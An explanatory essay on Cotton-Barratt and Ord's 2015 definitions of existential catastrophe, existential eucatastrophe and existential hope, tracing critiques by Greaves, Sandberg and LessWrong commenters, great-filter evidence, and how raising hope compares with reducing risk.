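# Existential hope: Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition and how it has been used

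## Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term prospects much better than they were before. It is the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of an event that would ruin those prospects. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord coined the term in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page technical report mainly about existential risk. They proposed a definition of existential catastrophe based on expected value and found that the definition had a natural opposite, so their account of hope depends on their account of catastrophe.

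Cotton-Barratt and Ord both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*, and it closed in April 2024. Tom Ough recounts its history in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Cotton-Barratt also had a post at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord helped start the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

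The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a future worth nothing, the expected value is 90. The units are arbitrary, and the actual future need not be worth 90. Expected value falls when better futures become less likely and worse ones more likely, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe in terms of this fall.

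### From extinction to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider two other definitions before giving their own. Under the simplest, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction, leaving no living descendants. They like this definition because its boundary is natural and anybody can understand it, but they object to it with a case they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and the last humans die. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though most of the damage came with the takeover, which made extinction only a matter of time.

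*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, refines the definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction. Extinction has to be premature, since the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not matter if equally intelligent and sentient successors take its place, and an empty Earth need not matter if people flourish elsewhere. But even the refined definition leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence for good, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

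Cotton-Barratt and Ord still advise writers to use the narrower term "extinction risk" when that is what they mean because, unlike "existential risk," it is not jargon.

Most of the field uses Bostrom's definition. Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Besides extinction, Bostrom includes three classes of catastrophe: humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in an irremediably flawed form, or might reach it without such flaws but then ruin its prospects. The regime in Example A destroys humanity's potential on the day it becomes inescapable, so this definition correctly places the catastrophe on that day.

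In Example B, the regime also takes over, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the inescapable one. But it is odd to call it one if humanity later escapes and recovers, since the loss of potential was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute this problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. The regime in Example B reduces that potential without eliminating it.

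Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Invented numbers can show how this applies to their Example B, in which a regime takes over. Suppose that expected value is 90 before the takeover. Under the regime, humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping to prospects again worth 90, and otherwise a future worth nothing, so expected value is now 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. The takeover has destroyed 99 percent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. An escape would be a similarly large gain. If the regime instead closes off the last chance of escape, expected value drops from 0.9 to 0, and humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach the same conclusion without numbers.

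Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss how much existential catastrophes can differ in size under their definition. The second loss is 0.9 units, about a hundredth of the first, yet both events count as existential catastrophes because the definition compares each loss with the expected value just before it. The supervolcano in Example A would also count, provided that life under the regime still had some positive value to lose. Anyone deciding where to direct effort would need to know the size of the loss in units, which the label does not give.

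The PDF that the institute hosted defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of "a large fraction" of expected value, but early readers quoted the definition as the loss of "most" expected value. The "most" wording appears in the comments under *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt's announcement of the report on the forum LessWrong on 10 January 2015, and in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog page by Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the institute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord probably revised the text after its release. An event that destroyed 40 percent of expected value would not be an existential catastrophe under the "most" wording, but might be under "a large fraction". Greaves, who adopts the "large fraction" form, deliberately leaves the threshold vague and would accept either 90 or 50 percent.

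Because expected value depends on the range of possible futures, an event can be an existential catastrophe even if everything turns out well. A commenter in the LessWrong thread proposed the Toba supereruption in prehistoric Sumatra as a past example, saying that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. Another replied that most of the value doesn't seem to have been lost, given the world today. The response was that humanity had a high probability of dying out during the event, which reduced expected value at the time by the same proportion. The second commenter conceded the point.

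Greaves considers an alternative definition that counts only actual losses. Under this definition, people living under a new dictatorship could not be sure that its arrival was a catastrophe, because it might turn out to be short-lived. Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes. For example, helping a stranger across the road could slightly alter which people are later born, and a century later one of them might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call the help a catastrophe, but she does not think this rules the definition out. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem but requires probabilities.

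### Whose probabilities?

A LessWrong commenter objected to the definition with the case of a comet that astronomers first think is unlikely to strike the Earth, and later think is nearly certain to. If expected value depends on what people believe, it falls sharply when the astronomers announce the news. The announcement would then be an existential catastrophe, although the comet's course has not changed. Another commenter drew out the absurd implication that people ought to keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks.

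Cotton-Barratt replied that he and Ord had specified objective probabilities to avoid this result, and the report does specify them, in a single sentence. When his questioner asked where such probabilities come from, he answered that philosophers dispute this and that the report did not need to take a side. He roughly thought that one could average the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. For practical purposes, he said, a reader might picture an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". The questioner could not see how an average of subjective opinions could be objective.

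What counts as a catastrophe depends on how much this observer knows. If the observer knows only what the public knows, the comet announcement is a catastrophe again. If the observer knew everything, in a world whose laws fix the future, the actual future would have a probability of 1 at all times, and no event could change expected value. Bostrom, for his own purposes, had taken probability to be the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence currently available. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. This is the right notion for deciding whether to enter the cave, but using it in a definition based on expected value would again make bad news count as a catastrophe.

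Greaves works through the options using a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has made it permanent. Then the public finds out. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery merely informs people of it, and she wants a definition that gives this result.

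Greaves begins with evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly an evaluator's evidence supports a claim, whatever the evaluator believes. A catastrophe can't be defined simply as a sharp fall in expected value as these probabilities change over time. In Secret lock-in, expected value falls when the regime's permanence is discovered, not when the regime becomes permanent. Human extinction would produce no fall, because nobody would be left to hold the evidence. The definition therefore needs a way to suppose that an event happens and calculate expected value under that supposition, and she compares two ways of doing this.

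Conditioning treats the supposed event as evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, the public's evidence in Secret lock-in before the discovery might support a 20 percent probability that the regime is permanent and the future is worth 0, and an 80 percent probability that the resistance will win and the future is worth 90. The expected value is then 72. Conditioning on the discovery raises the probability of permanence to 100 percent and cuts the expected value to 0, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

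Counterfactual imaging means considering what would be the case if the event happened, while holding fixed whatever the event does not cause. Finding proof that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the 20 percent probability stays with worlds in which the regime is permanent and the public learns of it, while the 80 percent moves to worlds in which the regime is vulnerable and the public has found misleading evidence. Setting aside any effect of despair on the resistance, expected value remains 72, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Imaging comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it to distinguish acts that cause good outcomes from acts that are only signs of them.

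Using objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, also gives this verdict. Chances at the level of fundamental physics won't work here because, as already noted, they never change if physics is deterministic. Greaves suggests using the chances that belong to large-scale descriptions of the world, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads, which it has even in a deterministic universe. President Kennedy meant this sort of chance when he put the likelihood of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. A large-scale description of Secret lock-in would include the regime's technology, whether or not anyone knew of it, so the chance of recovery falls at the takeover and the discovery doesn't change it.

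This is the nearest thing in the literature to what the 2015 report requires. Its weakness is that there are many large-scale theories, from chemistry to social science, and no obvious reason to privilege one. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, but that choice is awkward too, because once everybody knows that a catastrophe has happened, supposing that it happened changes nothing. She responds by assessing an event by the evidence people had before it. She also grants that it matters little in practice whether the discovery counts as a catastrophe. People could not make bad news about the regime less likely without making good news less likely too, so a definition that counts the discovery as a catastrophe would not misdirect their efforts.

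### Whose values, and a fraction of what?

Another complaint in the LessWrong thread was that the definition "transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'". The commenter suggested that, for believing Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. Expected value depends on the values of the person judging it, whereas a threat of extinction exists regardless of anyone's opinion.

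Cotton-Barratt accepted the description. Value, he wrote, is "deliberately subjective". The report uses the word for whatever it is that we care about and want in the world, and its authors point out that the word "desirable" does the same job in Bostrom's definition. To a reader who suspected a hidden utilitarianism, the reply in the thread was that the verdicts depend on a moral framework but that the definition is not tied to any particular one. (The Christian example is a poor one in any case. With objective probabilities, a proof that heaven never existed does not lower the chance of reaching it.)

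The reply is fair, but it means that extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as one, even though on some theories of value it would be relatively benign. Under the expected-value definition, extinction counts only if it causes a large enough loss of expected value. Someone who gives preventing suffering great priority over creating happiness, or who thinks that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves, may expect the future to have negative value. On that view, extinction would raise expected value. Greaves reports that both Cotton-Barratt and Ord later suggested to her, in correspondence, that a definition free of value terms might have some advantages, such as being usable by scientists who avoid moral language. She doubts that these advantages justify the attempt, and notes that the only such definitions available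 define existential catastrophe as extinction, which is too narrow.

Even with the values settled, the fraction of expected value lost depends on where zero is set. The invented regime reduces expected value from 90 to 0.9, a loss of 99 percent. If every possible future also included 100 units of value from happy aliens in a distant galaxy, whom nothing on Earth affects, expected value would fall from 190 to 100.9. That is a loss of only 47 percent, though humanity's situation is the same in both cases.

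Greaves's repair is to measure against a benchmark, the case in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The value of humanity's future is the difference between expected value as it stands and expected value in that case. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(supposing C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(supposing immediate, painless extinction)],

where α is the large fraction. With the aliens included, the right-hand bracket is 190 − 100 = 90, the loss is still 89.1, and the ratio is 99 percent again. The 2015 report says nothing of this, but its definition needs something of the kind. The repair does assume that extinction would be very bad. People who reject that assumption would need another benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

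Greaves adds the condition that the loss be permanent. A powerful sadist could create an astronomical number of people this century who all live in torment and leave no descendants, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but in the cases that concern people in practice, the whole of the future is worse. Greaves therefore prefers to speak of a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Permanent" has to mean that, at the time of the event, expectations are lower for all of the time to come. If it meant that humanity never in fact recovers, the problem in Example B would return.

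The threshold may be the least satisfactory part. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously in between. With continuous variation, a cut-off at 50 or 90 percent separates events that differ only slightly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the continuous case and proposes a much wider category of "grand challenges", where decisions could alter expected value by at least 0.1 percent. It keeps Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

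### When the expectation does not exist

Sandberg worries that the expected value of the future could be infinite or undefined, in which case losing a large fraction of it would be meaningless. This happens if there is no upper limit to how valuable a future can be and the probability of very valuable futures shrinks too slowly as their value rises. He grants that most people would find unlimited value suspect, but some believe in it, and he thinks the definition should work whatever kind of value the universe contains.

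He proposes comparing whole distributions instead of their averages. One distribution stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching each level of value, and a higher probability for at least one level. His example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. If some event cuts off its upper half, the average is still undefined, but the situation is plainly worse, and the original distribution dominates the new one.

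Dominance can only partly replace the definition. It ranks two prospects without measuring the gap between them, so it has no equivalent of the definition's "a large fraction". It also cannot rank many pairs. For example, a stable world government that ruled out both the best and the worst futures would neither dominate the present situation nor be dominated by it. Sandberg notes that there are many kinds of stochastic ordering and that the choice among them probably depends on one's theory of value.

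A milder form of the worry arises with finite numbers. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a small chance of an enormously valuable future can make up most of expected value, so an event that removed only that chance would count as a catastrophe. The reply was that this is correct, because a slim chance of settling the galaxy may well account for much of the value at stake, and losing it permanently would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people went on to lead good lives.

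### Ord's return to potential

Five years after the report, Ord returned to the older language of potential in *The Precipice* (2020), his book for general readers. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and includes a "failed world with no way back" among the possibilities. Others also define the term by potential. A review article, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), gives Bostrom's wording as the definition of existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes outcomes that destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential, and reserves "extinction risk" for biological extinction, much as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised.

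One reason to prefer the word "potential" is that it requires fewer assumptions. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that a definition by expected value requires premises about how good we can currently expect the future to be, and few people could state theirs with any confidence. But potential is also hard to work with. A forecasting researcher who posts as Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, recalls trying to write forecasting questions close to Ord's definition and struggling to find satisfactory criteria for when humanity's potential has been destroyed.

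Greaves argues that there is no real choice here. She considers the possible meanings of "potential", two of which Ord mentions in a note to his book. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. In a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow, as in Example B, the best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen. It could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. But that assumption rules out the scenarios that cause concern, since a humanity that always chose the best policy would not keep itself under a dictatorship. The remaining option is to weigh each future by its actual probability, which makes potential the same as expected value. Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

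The argument is convincing against the best-future reading as she states it, but it is less clear that it refutes the thought behind that reading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has a 9 percent chance of a future worth 1,000 and otherwise a future worth nothing, for an expected value of 90. An event then guarantees a future worth 100 and rules out anything better. Expected value has risen slightly, but the best attainable future is worth nine tenths less. The event resembles "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below technological maturity, and which Bostrom lists among the forms of existential catastrophe. If the best future were instead worth a million, the event would also greatly reduce expected value, and the two measures would agree. But when the best future is improbable and not quite valuable enough to make up for it, people who speak of lost potential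 and people who speak of lost expected value will disagree about whether such an event is a catastrophe.

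## Existential eucatastrophe and existential hope

If the takeover in Example B is a catastrophe because it lowers expected value, then escaping the regime must count as a gain, because it raises expected value again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the escape balances out the earlier loss, and they call it an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event after which there is "much more expected value" than before.

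In the invented figures for Example B, an escape raises expected value from 0.9 back to 90. Greaves thinks it is natural to describe such a history as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

An existential eucatastrophe is an event, and existential hope is the chance of one, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Under the regime, humanity's existential hope is its 1 in 100 chance of escaping, whether or not anyone feels hopeful.

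The same act can increase both existential risk and existential hope. A commenter under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement on LessWrong imagined that an alien craft looking for intelligent life had passed the solar system and would soon be out of radio range. If humanity called it back, the aliens might destroy the Earth, or they might raise humanity to their own level of civilisation, which the commenter called a eucatastrophe. To justify the call, one would have to know that it raised expected value overall, not only that it increased existential hope.

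### Why the event must be improbable

Expected value includes every possible good event, weighted by its probability. When a nearly certain good event happens, it adds little to expected value, because nearly all of its value was already counted.

A short calculation shows how improbable a eucatastrophe has to be. Suppose that an event has probability p and that no possible future is worth less than nothing. Expected value before the event is then at least p times expected value after it, because the futures without the event cannot subtract anything. Therefore

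EV(after) ÷ EV(before) ≤ 1/p.

If no future is worse than nothing, an event with an even chance of happening can at most double expected value, and one with a 1 percent chance can raise it at most a hundredfold. The escape reaches that hundredfold limit because a future without escape is worth nothing. If some futures are worse than nothing, the increase can be larger. For example, an even chance of 100 or −90 has an expected value of 5, so getting the good outcome multiplies expected value by 20.

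A eucatastrophe has to be an unlikely event without which the future would probably be worth much less. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is also extremely unlikely, but it is not a eucatastrophe because nothing of value depends on it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life. They say that it may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future, and they add multicellular life and intelligence as examples "to the extent that they were not inevitable". This condition is too weak, because the examples work only if these steps were improbable. An event with a 90 percent chance is not inevitable, but by the calculation above it can raise expected value by at most 11 percent.

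Cotton-Barratt and Ord also speak of the planet's future, which matters because if life was bound to arise on many planets, its appearance on this one might have transformed the Earth's prospects while hardly changing those of the universe. Greaves's benchmark of immediate human extinction can't apply to a time before there were humans, so the natural substitute is a planet that stays lifeless.

### Great filters

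Cotton-Barratt and Ord generalise from these examples to the passing of any "great filter". In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) observes that space near us looks dead. He argues that a civilisation able to spread between stars would probably fill its galaxy and visibly alter it, and that nobody seems to have done so. He lists nine stages from lifeless matter to such an expansion, beginning with the right star system and including simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals. Humanity is at the eighth. Since nothing we can see has reached the ninth, at least one step must be very improbable.

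Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, give an example with eleven steps, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that a given star system completes all eleven is 1 in 10²², and the observable universe has roughly 10²² stars. If nearly all the value lies at the end of the sequence, each step a planet completes multiplies the planet's expected value by a hundred, the same factor as in the escape from the regime. Some critics reply that the search for alien life has barely begun, so it is not surprising that it has found none. Wilman and colleagues answer that an expansion on the scale Hanson describes would have been easy to detect by now.

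Passing a great filter is by definition a eucatastrophe, but whether the Earth has passed one is unknown. The filter could still lie ahead, in which case humanity's prospects are poor and passing it would be the eucatastrophe. Wilman and colleagues recount that Bostrom hoped probes would find Mars sterile, because if life had arisen independently on two neighbouring planets, it would probably arise easily, and the filter would more likely be ahead of us.

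Finding Mars sterile would be good news but not a eucatastrophe, at least if the probabilities are objective. It would change only what people know about humanity's chances, as the public's discovery does in Secret lock-in. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Sandberg describes existential hope as the chance that our future is much greater than we expect, which does not distinguish a change in humanity's chances from a change in what people know about them.

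### Were the past examples improbable?

Life appeared early in the Earth's history, but a selection effect weakens this as evidence that life starts easily. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve, and a planet like the Earth can support life for only five or six billion, then only planets where life started early will produce intelligent observers.

Hanson explains a related effect with locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks, which would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where they succeed, the third lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the last two take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other. The time a hard step took is therefore almost no guide to its difficulty.

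Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compares a fast origin of life with a slow one while trying to allow for the selection effect. Microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of at least 3 to 1 in favour of a fast origin, and carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago raises the odds to about 13 to 1. If that is right, life was close to inevitable on the early Earth, and its origin, the leading example of a eucatastrophe, does not qualify as one. Kipping adds that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare. The improbable event might then have been the formation of a suitable planet.

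Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, are more cautious. They use a different method for handling selection effects and conclude that life could be very rare despite its early start. The two results are compatible, since odds of 13 to 1 still allow for a slow origin, but together they make the example doubtful.

Multicellular life is a worse example. It is thought to have originated independently more than 40 times (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*), so it was probably not unlikely on Earth. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) argues that even complex multicellularity was not an exceptionally unlikely step, because it arose several times, though he allows that it may have been especially difficult in animals. He prefers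 two candidates that Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not mention. The first is oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which evolved only once. The second is the eukaryotic cell, the complex type that makes up animals, plants and fungi. He is less sure of the second because it appeared fairly soon after oxygen built up in the atmosphere.

Intelligence has more support. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight sets of proposed "hard steps", all of which include the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. But Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, complex life came late because the Earth's surface was at first unfit for it, and each advance followed when conditions allowed. They do not claim to have refuted the older model. If they are right, none of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's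 biological examples raised expected value very much, because the later steps were already likely when life began.

### Greaves's candidates

Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates. She suggests the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence as future candidates. She offers all of these tentatively and gives no probabilities, so we cannot tell which would meet the definition.

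The industrial revolution made rapid growth in population and living standards possible. Whether it was a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it was beforehand and on what would have happened otherwise. If some other region would have industrialised a few centuries later, the gain in expected value was perhaps modest. Industrial technology also led to nuclear weapons and other sources of existential risk, which reduce the gain.

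Space settlement raises a similar difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that there would be any eucatastrophes if a humanity that avoids extinction will expand through space anyway. On that assumption, expected value already includes most of the benefit of settlement, so the first colony would add little. Likewise, building friendly AI would be a eucatastrophe only if failure was likely. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of success, succeeding could raise expected value by at most a ninth, unless failure had negative value. If the chance was 5 percent, succeeding could raise it twentyfold.

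### How much is "much more"?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how large the rise in expected value must be. Greaves requires an increase "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value of humanity's future. In a footnote, she credits Ord with observing that one could instead require an increase of "many times" the existing value, and says it isn't clear which version, if either, would be more useful.

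The two tests give different results in the regime example. Suppose a defector gives the resistance the plans of the surveillance system, raising the chance of escape from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Expected value doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. Because the increase equals the existing value, the defection is a eucatastrophe by Greaves's test, but it fails the stricter one. The stricter test seems closer to what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind, since humanity still has a 98 percent chance of never escaping. But an event that doubled expected value from 45 to 90 would also fail the stricter test, although the gain would be fifty times larger.

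The choice should depend on the threshold for catastrophes, which Greaves would put at either 50 or 90 percent. Doubling exactly reverses a loss of 50 percent, so her own test for eucatastrophes fits the 50 percent threshold. Reversing a loss of 90 percent, say from 90 to 9, takes a tenfold rise, an increase of nine times the existing value, so "many times" fits the 90 percent threshold. Combining the 90 percent threshold with the doubling test would imply that a fall from 90 to 45 was not a catastrophe but that the recovery was a eucatastrophe.

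Two further cases are a problem for any test of this kind. First, if humanity's future has negative expected value, even a trivial improvement is greater than the existing value, so Greaves's wording would make it a eucatastrophe. Second, a large rise can be divided into small ones. If the resistance improves its chances from 1 percent to certainty in twenty equal proportional stages, each stage raises expected value by about 26 percent. No stage is a eucatastrophe on either test, but the whole campaign is. The industrial revolution, which took generations, could be divided in the same way, and the definition doesn't specify where one event ends and the next begins.

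### The choice of name

The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's essay on fairy stories. Flieger, in *On Fairy Stories*, traces the essay to a lecture Tolkien gave at the University of St Andrews in March 1939 and expanded for publication in 1947. Tolkien could not find a word for the opposite of tragedy, so he added the Greek prefix *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe" in its older sense of a sudden turn in a plot. In a passage reproduced in Sefaria's *Eucatastrophe Defined*, he calls this happy turn a miraculous grace, "never to be counted on to recur".

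Tolkien's term fits some cases better than others. According to Flieger, a eucatastrophe in a story needs a believable threat of disaster beforehand, or the reversal loses its effect. An escape from a nearly inescapable regime fits this pattern, but the origin of life does not, since nobody was in danger and the change may have been gradual. Cotton-Barratt and Ord keep Tolkien's idea that the good event was unlikely, but their definition does not require it to be sudden or to avert a disaster.

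Earlier drafts of their report used only "existential eucatastrophe". Somebody pointed out that the word was very obscure and that most readers would notice "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. Finding a replacement was hard because, as Cotton-Barratt explained in an online discussion soon after publication, English has no everyday opposite of "risk" that means the chance of something good. He and Ord wanted a term that would give at least roughly the right impression, and settled on "existential hope".

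Readers suggested other terms. "Existential dream" had pleasant associations, but a dream does not sound like something one can increase or decrease, and the person who proposed the term meant it for the event itself. Someone replied that "existential reward" fell flat and had the wrong meaning. Readers also suggested "existential opportunity", "profit" and "gain", though the last two sounded commercial even to the person who suggested them.

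One reader warned that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, and that it would add to the confusion caused by "existential risk", which already made people think of existentialist philosophy. He would have preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had not noticed the problem, and thought it worth knowing about but not necessarily a reason to abandon the term. Later writers used "existential hope" for an attitude as well as for the chance of an extremely good outcome.

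## Whether raising existential hope differs from reducing existential risk

Cotton-Barratt and Ord infer from their definitions that because people should try to avoid existential catastrophes, they should also seek existential eucatastrophes. Their argument is that if outcomes are judged by expected value, a gain matters as much as a loss of the same size, so there is equal reason to pursue it. Few people who accept that measure would object, but it is less clear that the advice would lead anyone to do something they were not already doing to reduce existential risk.

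Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people were already following both strategies. Some identify specific threats and avert them, which reduces existential risk. Others steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come", which they count as increasing existential hope. In the LessWrong announcement, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make advanced AI safe, was naturally seen as reducing risk, and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as increasing hope. He added that MIRI would also be increasing hope if it aimed to build a safe AI itself.

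He gave two more examples in another online discussion at the time: government that pays more attention to the long term, and a shift in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering. But he said the first might be beneficial because existential risk would be lower once the world had such a government, and the second because vast future suffering would be much less likely. Both would then raise hope by preventing something bad.

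This is consistent with the definition, because becoming safe can itself be a eucatastrophe if the danger was great enough. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, removing a 90 percent risk of one multiplies expected value by ten. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk over the next century at about one in six. Removing that risk raises expected value by only a fifth, far short of doubling it. On Ord's estimate, reaching a well-prepared world would be a eucatastrophe only if it brought some benefit besides a safe century.

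### One event with two labels

Greaves examines the overlap with an abstract model in which some event S would make the future much better, but even the future without S would be much better than extinction. In an example with invented numbers, the future is worth 100 if S happens and 10 if it does not. Extinction is worth 0, but it has no probability in the example and serves only as the benchmark.

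| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if S fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |

If S has a 50 percent chance of happening, its success or failure changes expected value by 45, which is 82 percent of the earlier expected value. S is a eucatastrophe by Greaves's test, which requires a rise comparable to the existing value, and the failure of S is a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 percent loss. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope.

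The equivalence fails to hold when S is very likely or very unlikely. If S is 99 percent likely, it is close to the status quo, so its arrival changes little and only its failure would be a catastrophe. Everybody should expect S to fail if it is 1 percent likely, and then only its success would be a large change.

However, an extra percentage point on the chance of S is worth 0.9 units in every row. Moving from 1 to 2 percent does as much good as moving from 98 to 99 percent, though the first raises hope and the second reduces risk. The labels are still a rough guide to how much is left to gain. At 99 percent, promoting S can add at most 0.9 units, and the main task is to protect what is already likely. At 1 percent, it could add up to 89.1 units, provided someone knows how to raise the chance of S.

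### Missed chances and general preparation

Greaves's second exception concerns what counts as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, but never founding such a settlement is not. One could therefore call the founding a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

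Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar point about Bostrom's definition, which measures losses against the best future humanity could reach. By that standard, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe, so they concede that in some ways their advice is not new. But they argue that people think more easily about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to speak of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

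Describing an action as raising existential hope rather than reducing existential risk does not change its expected value, but it may change which actions people consider. Someone listing threats will look for things that could happen, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, and can easily leave out the possibility that something good never happens. This seems to me the strongest argument for the new term that can be based on the distinction between events and non-events.

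Greaves is less persuaded by the claim that robust preparation raises existential hope. She finds the connection "obscure", because preparation is in principle neutral between raising hope and reducing risk. If the obstacles ahead are further dangers, preparing for them is an indirect and general way of reducing existential risk. Her objection applies to CSER, and also to long-term government to the extent that its benefit is greater safety. The best defence is the earlier point that reaching a safe state can itself be a eucatastrophe, but it works only if the prior risk was very high.

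### When the aims conflict

The two aims can also conflict. In a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

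The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future in that case, and P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the action, then

change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

Let K be 100. The world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from greater safety and loses 1 × 5 = 5 from the worse future. Someone who cared only about existential risk would still choose the world government, despite the net loss of 4.

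Such conflicts would disappear if every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, since the only way to improve prospects would then be to make the high-value futures more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons to expect this and rejects them. One objection is that groups with different values might divide up space. The future could then have almost any fraction of its possible value, depending on how much each group controlled.

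A 5 percent change in expected value is too small to count as an existential catastrophe if it is a loss, or a eucatastrophe if it is a gain. The 2015 paper has no term for changes of this size, though one was already in use.

### Trajectory changes

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes the world's "development trajectory" as a rough summary of how the future will unfold, like a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. A trajectory change alters the graphs, whereas speeding up development only moves the world along them faster. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so he mainly sped up development. The US Constitution was different, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have said something else, and it is now hard to amend.

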